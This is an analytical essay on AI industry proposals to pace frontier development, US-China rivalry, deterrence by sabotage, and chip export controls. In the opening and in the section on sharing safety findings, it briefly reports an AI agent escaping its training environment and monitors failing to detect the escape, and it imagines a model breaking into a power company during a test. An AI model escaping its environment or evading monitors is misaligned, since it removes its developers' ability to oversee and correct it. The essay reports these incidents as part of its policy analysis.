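In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after an AI agent escaped its training environment. The company says it did so "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

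On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

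They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is pretraining loss in another form. A perplexity of four means that a model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity does not capture the effects of later training, a limitation Kaplan noted in pretraining loss.

The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that OpenAI has not proposed where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if an independent body decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it is right if each developer decides for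 itself, because a company that wants to continue would be giving itself permission.

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on the same day. It proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. By then, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

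The essay also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (its trained parameters) from theft. He adds that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

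### The charge that pacing serves the companies

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and it wanted the government to require the whole industry to adopt practices Anthropic already followed. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likewise calls Amodei's fears a convenient way to crush competitors.

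Whether this criticism is fair depends on the rule. Audits favour large companies because much of the cost is fixed. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earned $20 billion a year but 20% at one that earned $100 million. A speed limit at the frontier holds back the leaders and gives smaller companies time to catch up. Amodei asks for both audits and speed limits, whereas a leading company that only wanted to shut out newcomers would oppose speed limits.

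Amodei's views on other laws also count against the charge of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal AI law. Amodei also thinks companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with AI regulations. A company seeking protection from regulators would normally oppose both positions.

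The suspicion of a cartel is harder to dismiss. Training and research are very expensive, and if all the leading companies cut back together, they would save money without losing customers to one another. Like Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, they could also use the freed chips to serve more customers. A joint slowdown could be safer and more profitable, and outsiders could not easily tell whether safety or profit was the main motive. Felstead opposes a general exemption for this reason and wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

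Sacks and others in Silicon Valley object that a slowdown would help foreign rivals who are less concerned about safety. Amodei partly accepts this, and would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. He also suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that the United States and its adversaries would share. He argues, in a passage that ABC News quotes, that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. He expects such a limit to be harder to agree on than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons or a promise to test models before release.

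Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic from the other direction, for continuing to race to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he thinks Anthropic's example makes up for it. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Mowshowitz worries that recruits may exaggerate to fit in. Even if the method works, a company can adopt a rival's safety practice without also developing AI at the rival's pace.

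### Whether anyone slowed down at a cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays. OpenAI's pauses came after its own models escaped, much as an airline grounds its planes after discovering a fault, so a company with no rivals might have paused too.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui reports that by 11 September demand for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Chips that are not training a model can serve customers, so a pause then may have hurt OpenAI less than usual.

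Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint because no accident forced it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead. Anthropic would have had reason to do some of the work even without any concern for the public, since better security also stops competitors from stealing the model.

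The delay also applied only to pretraining, so Anthropic could still use reinforcement learning to improve the models it already had. But in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley points out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would probably slow its other work on capabilities.

Anthropic partly met Sacks's challenge by slowing down without a law or an exemption. But six weeks is only about a ninth of the shortest delay Amodei hoped for, and it will delay the whole frontier only if competitors do not move ahead in the meantime.

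### Whether rivals followed

The promise to admit evaluators spread quickly from Anthropic to OpenAI, and the accord extended outside auditing to other companies. There is much less evidence that restraint on speed has spread. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Google had released four models in seven weeks. OpenAI had also released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to its September model. Artificial Analysis ranked that model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of the latest of Google's four.

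These releases are weak evidence about the speed of training after September, because developers often spend months training and testing a model before they release it. Models released in the first half of 2027 will show more clearly whether anyone slowed down. A new model may also be cheaper to use without being more capable. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, performed about as well as the leading models on coding tasks at roughly half the cost.

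In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's data to calculate that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about ten months at the earlier pace. A short pause therefore gives up far more progress than it once would have, but a developer that halved its speed would still be moving about three and a half times as fast as in those earlier years. Most of the data come from before the September pause, so they cannot show whether pacing has worked.

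Rivals had little opportunity to respond to Anthropic's delay, which became news only on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). They had known about OpenAI's slowdown since August. Anthropic slowed its training about three months later, but Amodei attributed this to a higher safety standard, not to OpenAI's example.

Google's releases could fit either Tan's model or Fudenberg and Koh's, in which a company that is behind races until it has caught up. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, another of the four new models, first. If Google slows down now that it has caught up, that would support Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas if it keeps racing while its rivals hold back, that would support Tan's.

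### Whether anyone could check

The public knows about OpenAI's pauses mainly from OpenAI itself. Anthropic's delay should be easier to verify, because evaluators with employee-like access would be very unlikely to miss a large training run. Rivals would still depend on what those evaluators are allowed to publish, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's October assessment.

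Karpf doubts that such evaluators can be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's engineers may also hope for a job there. Karpf thinks the arrangement would be more like the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

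Amodei's proposed law would address part of this criticism by requiring embedded evaluators, but it would also need to specify who pays them and who can dismiss them. Their independence matters more for judging whether a model is safe than for checking a pause. Whether a company has started a training run is a matter of fact, so any employee who knew the truth could expose an evaluator who lied about it. An evaluator who judged a model's safety too generously could defend that judgment as a difference of opinion.

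## Rivalry between the United States and China

The strongest argument against slowing AI development is that a rival state would take the lead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a US Treasury official's answer to calls for a slowdown: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On this view, American restraint would change who builds the most powerful AI first without making the world safer, and the new leader might be less careful.

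Amodei accepts much of this. He warns, in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that Chinese projects would take risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that governments will soon be able to use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. Amodei therefore sets the condition that democracies slow down by no more than their lead.

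### How much delay a lead can buy

Suppose American developers are three months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Americans lose half a month of their lead every month, so after six months the two sides are level. By then, American AI is three months behind where it would otherwise have been. A gentler or sharper slowdown would change how long the lead lasts, but the total delay would still be three months.

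In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei also suggested using only part of the lead. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, companies might use six months of that lead to make their systems safe, though he admitted that even this might prove futile. A quarter of a three-month lead would be about three weeks.

A lead allows a longer delay if followers depend on the leaders. *America First*, an essay that describes its reasoning as speculation, argues that if American companies slowed down, progress on open-weight models in other countries would probably slow too. Followers can study the leaders' published methods and train their own models on the leaders' outputs. If American developers halved their speed and Chinese developers slowed by a quarter as a result, a three-month lead would last a year and allow a six-month delay.

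The essay also points out that companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress as much. That would help preserve the American lead but do little about the danger of losing control of a model inside the company that built it.

### How large the lead is

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. China therefore leads the United States in open-weight models but trails it overall.

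Raschka's estimate compares only models that the public can use. If American companies keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later but may not have closed that gap, since Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from its training data. Both figures are compatible with Amodei's estimate that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

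The difference in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use energy less efficiently. The estimate compares only two sites, not the countries' total capacity, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

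Chinese developers can stay close with less computing power partly because catching up is easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that each new advance at the frontier takes more computing power and data, while followers can copy what already works. If the United States stopped while China was three months behind, China might therefore need more than three months to pull ahead, because once its developers caught up, they would have to make the next advances themselves, with fewer chips. So Amodei's condition may be stricter than necessary, though a cautious government might not want to test that.

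Bauschard objects that a general lead in AI means little unless someone specifies what the lead is in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more robots, factories and AI in daily use. To matter militarily, a lead must let one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disabling its rival's weapons through cyberattacks, and must last longer than the few months before the next model release. Benchmark scores and data centre size cannot establish whether a lead meets these conditions.

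### The case for a national race

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential argument that the United States should compete fiercely. He argued that it could "cash in" part of a healthy lead, using the time to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

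Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this position:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Another country is already racing or probably will.

They dispute the second assumption because a small lead may not be enough. AI thirty steps beyond today's might overwhelm a country whose AI was fifteen steps beyond today's, but not one whose AI was twenty-nine steps beyond. The country behind could also steal the leader's model. AI companies' security generally reaches only the second or third level on a five-level scale, where the fifth level can stop a determined attack by a capable state.

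In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find further gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China to attack first, and then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator at home. The plan also depends on an American government using its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

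### If the rival races anyway

The main objection to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own position is that restraint achieves little against a country that will race whatever happens. Most of the danger would then exist already, and holding back would only make defeat more likely. The following invented probabilities illustrate the problem:

| | Catastrophe | China dominates | United States dominates | Nobody dominates |
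|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only China races | 15% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Both race | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Neither races | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

If China is certain to race, the United States would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points by racing too, but it would lower the chance of Chinese domination by 45 points. Even if the United States saw no benefit in dominating others, it would do better to race unless it considered a catastrophe more than nine times as bad as Chinese domination. Someone who expects a catastrophe to mean human extinction might well consider it that much worse.

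The answer changes if China would hold back as long as the United States did. If the United States raced anyway, the risk of catastrophe would rise from 5% to 20%, and the chance of Chinese domination would rise from zero to 40%. The only gain would be a 40% chance of American domination.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country's conduct affects what its rival does. Settling the disagreement therefore depends largely on evidence about China, which a theoretical argument cannot provide.

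### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues name three risks in their title: the United States could lose the AI race, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI that wins it. The risk of war comes partly from the difficulty of measuring AI's military power. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they may disagree about how much power a new model provides. Both countries could therefore enter a crisis expecting to win. A cyberattack could make this worse if the victim did not know that its forces were compromised.

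FP Analytics warned in a 2025 report, cited by Bauschard, that Beijing might act pre-emptively if it believed American companies were close to AGI, either by moving against Taiwan or by disrupting the American AI effort. Taiwan's disputed status could lead to war even if the island were not an important chip maker. A large American lead might therefore make the United States feel safer while making China more willing to take risks.

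Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy a rival's AI programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so either would be reluctant to start a war over research that looked harmless. The risk would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

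Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid a race by improving AI safety, both alone and with China, and sharing what it learns. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish solutions to safety problems.

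The comparison is imperfect because a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more destructive, while a technique that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. American officials might therefore refuse to share the most valuable safety research. It would be easier to share findings that give little advantage, such as how a model escaped its test environment or which monitoring methods failed to detect the escape.

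### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, suggested a different way to prevent a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would stop the project:

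1. They would spy on the project to learn how far it had advanced.
2. They would sabotage it covertly, for instance by interfering with a training run.
3. If that failed, they would openly attack its computers or power supply through cyberspace.
4. As a last resort, they would bomb its data centres.

A country that expected this response would have little reason to try. Such deterrence does not require trust or a treaty, and it could restrain even a rival determined to race, which is the case where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument for restraint is weakest.

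Their main objection is that MAIM could start the war it is supposed to prevent. AI developers have strong reasons to improve their defences, and AI may help them do it. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there.

Deterrence also works only if each side knows what would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is a definite event, but no one can say exactly which training run counts as an attempt to reach superintelligence first. A country might provoke an attack without realising that its training run would do so, especially if its leaders did not take superintelligence seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers manage without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets.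 MAIM could therefore delay the development of superintelligence but not stop it permanently.

They do not reject deterrence altogether. An unrestrained race would also increase the danger of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether it would be more dangerous than deterrence. Their uncertainty is reasonable, since nobody has tried MAIM and nuclear deterrence has had several near misses.

### Whether China is racing

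China's government wants to be a leader in AI. A 2017 national plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses mostly on using AI in industry, science and public services, and aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. These goals show that China wants economic benefits from AI, but they do not single out superintelligence as something to reach first.

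President Xi Jinping's public statements fit this reading. During his state visit to Washington in September 2026, he said that China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). These statements are weak evidence of his intentions, because a country racing in secret would also have reason to make them.

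Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures exclude state funding, which matters more in China, and both countries have increased their spending since. In February 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing and AI over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta each spent more than that on data centres and other equipment in 2025 alone.

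Some Chinese companies aim to build AGI or superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. But many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which the Chinese government would be unlikely to allow if it believed these models would soon determine who ruled the world.

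Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those who tell it have an interest in doing so. OpenAI, for example, has argued that certain copyright rules would damage America's chances against China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the technology companies Palantir and Scale AI won large government contracts while the idea of a race was taking hold. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups that stood to gain from confrontation exaggerated foreign threats.

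An interested party can still be right, and most of the evidence against a Chinese race comes from public sources. A secret government project might not appear in official plans. But it would need a great many chips, and Horinger's size suggests that China has not yet built anything to match the largest American data centres. The available evidence therefore points to strong commercial and national competition, but no state-led race to build superintelligence.

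China's aims matter much more for negotiation than for Amodei's condition. Chinese companies that follow a few months behind the frontier for purely commercial reasons will still reach dangerous capabilities soon after American companies do. In a negotiation, however, a government that mainly wants economic growth from AI gives up less by accepting a limit on superintelligence than one that hopes to use it to dominate the world.

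### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed at a higher level in 2026. When President Trump visited China in May, the two leaders agreed to seek a relationship of "strategic stability", according to People's Daily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side in a dialogue on AI planned for September. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the negotiators to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty.

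The September summit in Washington produced a more modest result. Both governments confirmed an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026)). They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

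If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government. A quick explanation over such a hotline could stop China from retaliating. But a government can warn only about incidents it knows of, so the speed of a warning depends on how quickly companies discover and report them. OpenAI took about a week to discover the Hugging Face breach.

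The AI safety channel does not limit what either country can build. The leaders seem to differ on how serious the danger is. Naharnet reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. According to the White House, they agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). That could make a future agreement harder to write, because negotiators would need separate terms for ordinary AI and the systems they wanted to restrict.

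### Export controls on both sides

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces the policy to a shift over the previous two years from concern that anybody might misuse advanced AI to concern that China would reach AGI first.

Anthropic is among the strongest supporters of these controls. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for the company that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic also stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they operate. Amodei wants the United States to keep the controls while it seeks an agreement with China on AI safety.

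The two aims are partly compatible. Chip controls may lengthen the American lead, which under Amodei's condition gives American companies more time to slow down. But the controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which would eventually weaken the controls and make it harder for inspectors to track the world's chip supply. China may also see little point in promising to slow down while the United States is already using the controls to slow it.

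American policy has not been consistent either. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the United States is not fully committed to a race. The loosening could equally reflect pressure from Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips.

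China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026, three weeks after the summit. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

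The proposal weakens one argument that China is not racing. Rendall and colleagues pointed to the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China is now drafting such controls. The draft controls are still much looser than nuclear secrecy, and the commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The ministry also lists preventing misuse among its aims. A licensing system could help with this by letting Beijing keep a dangerous model from spreading abroad, as long as the system did not let the developer release the model's weights.
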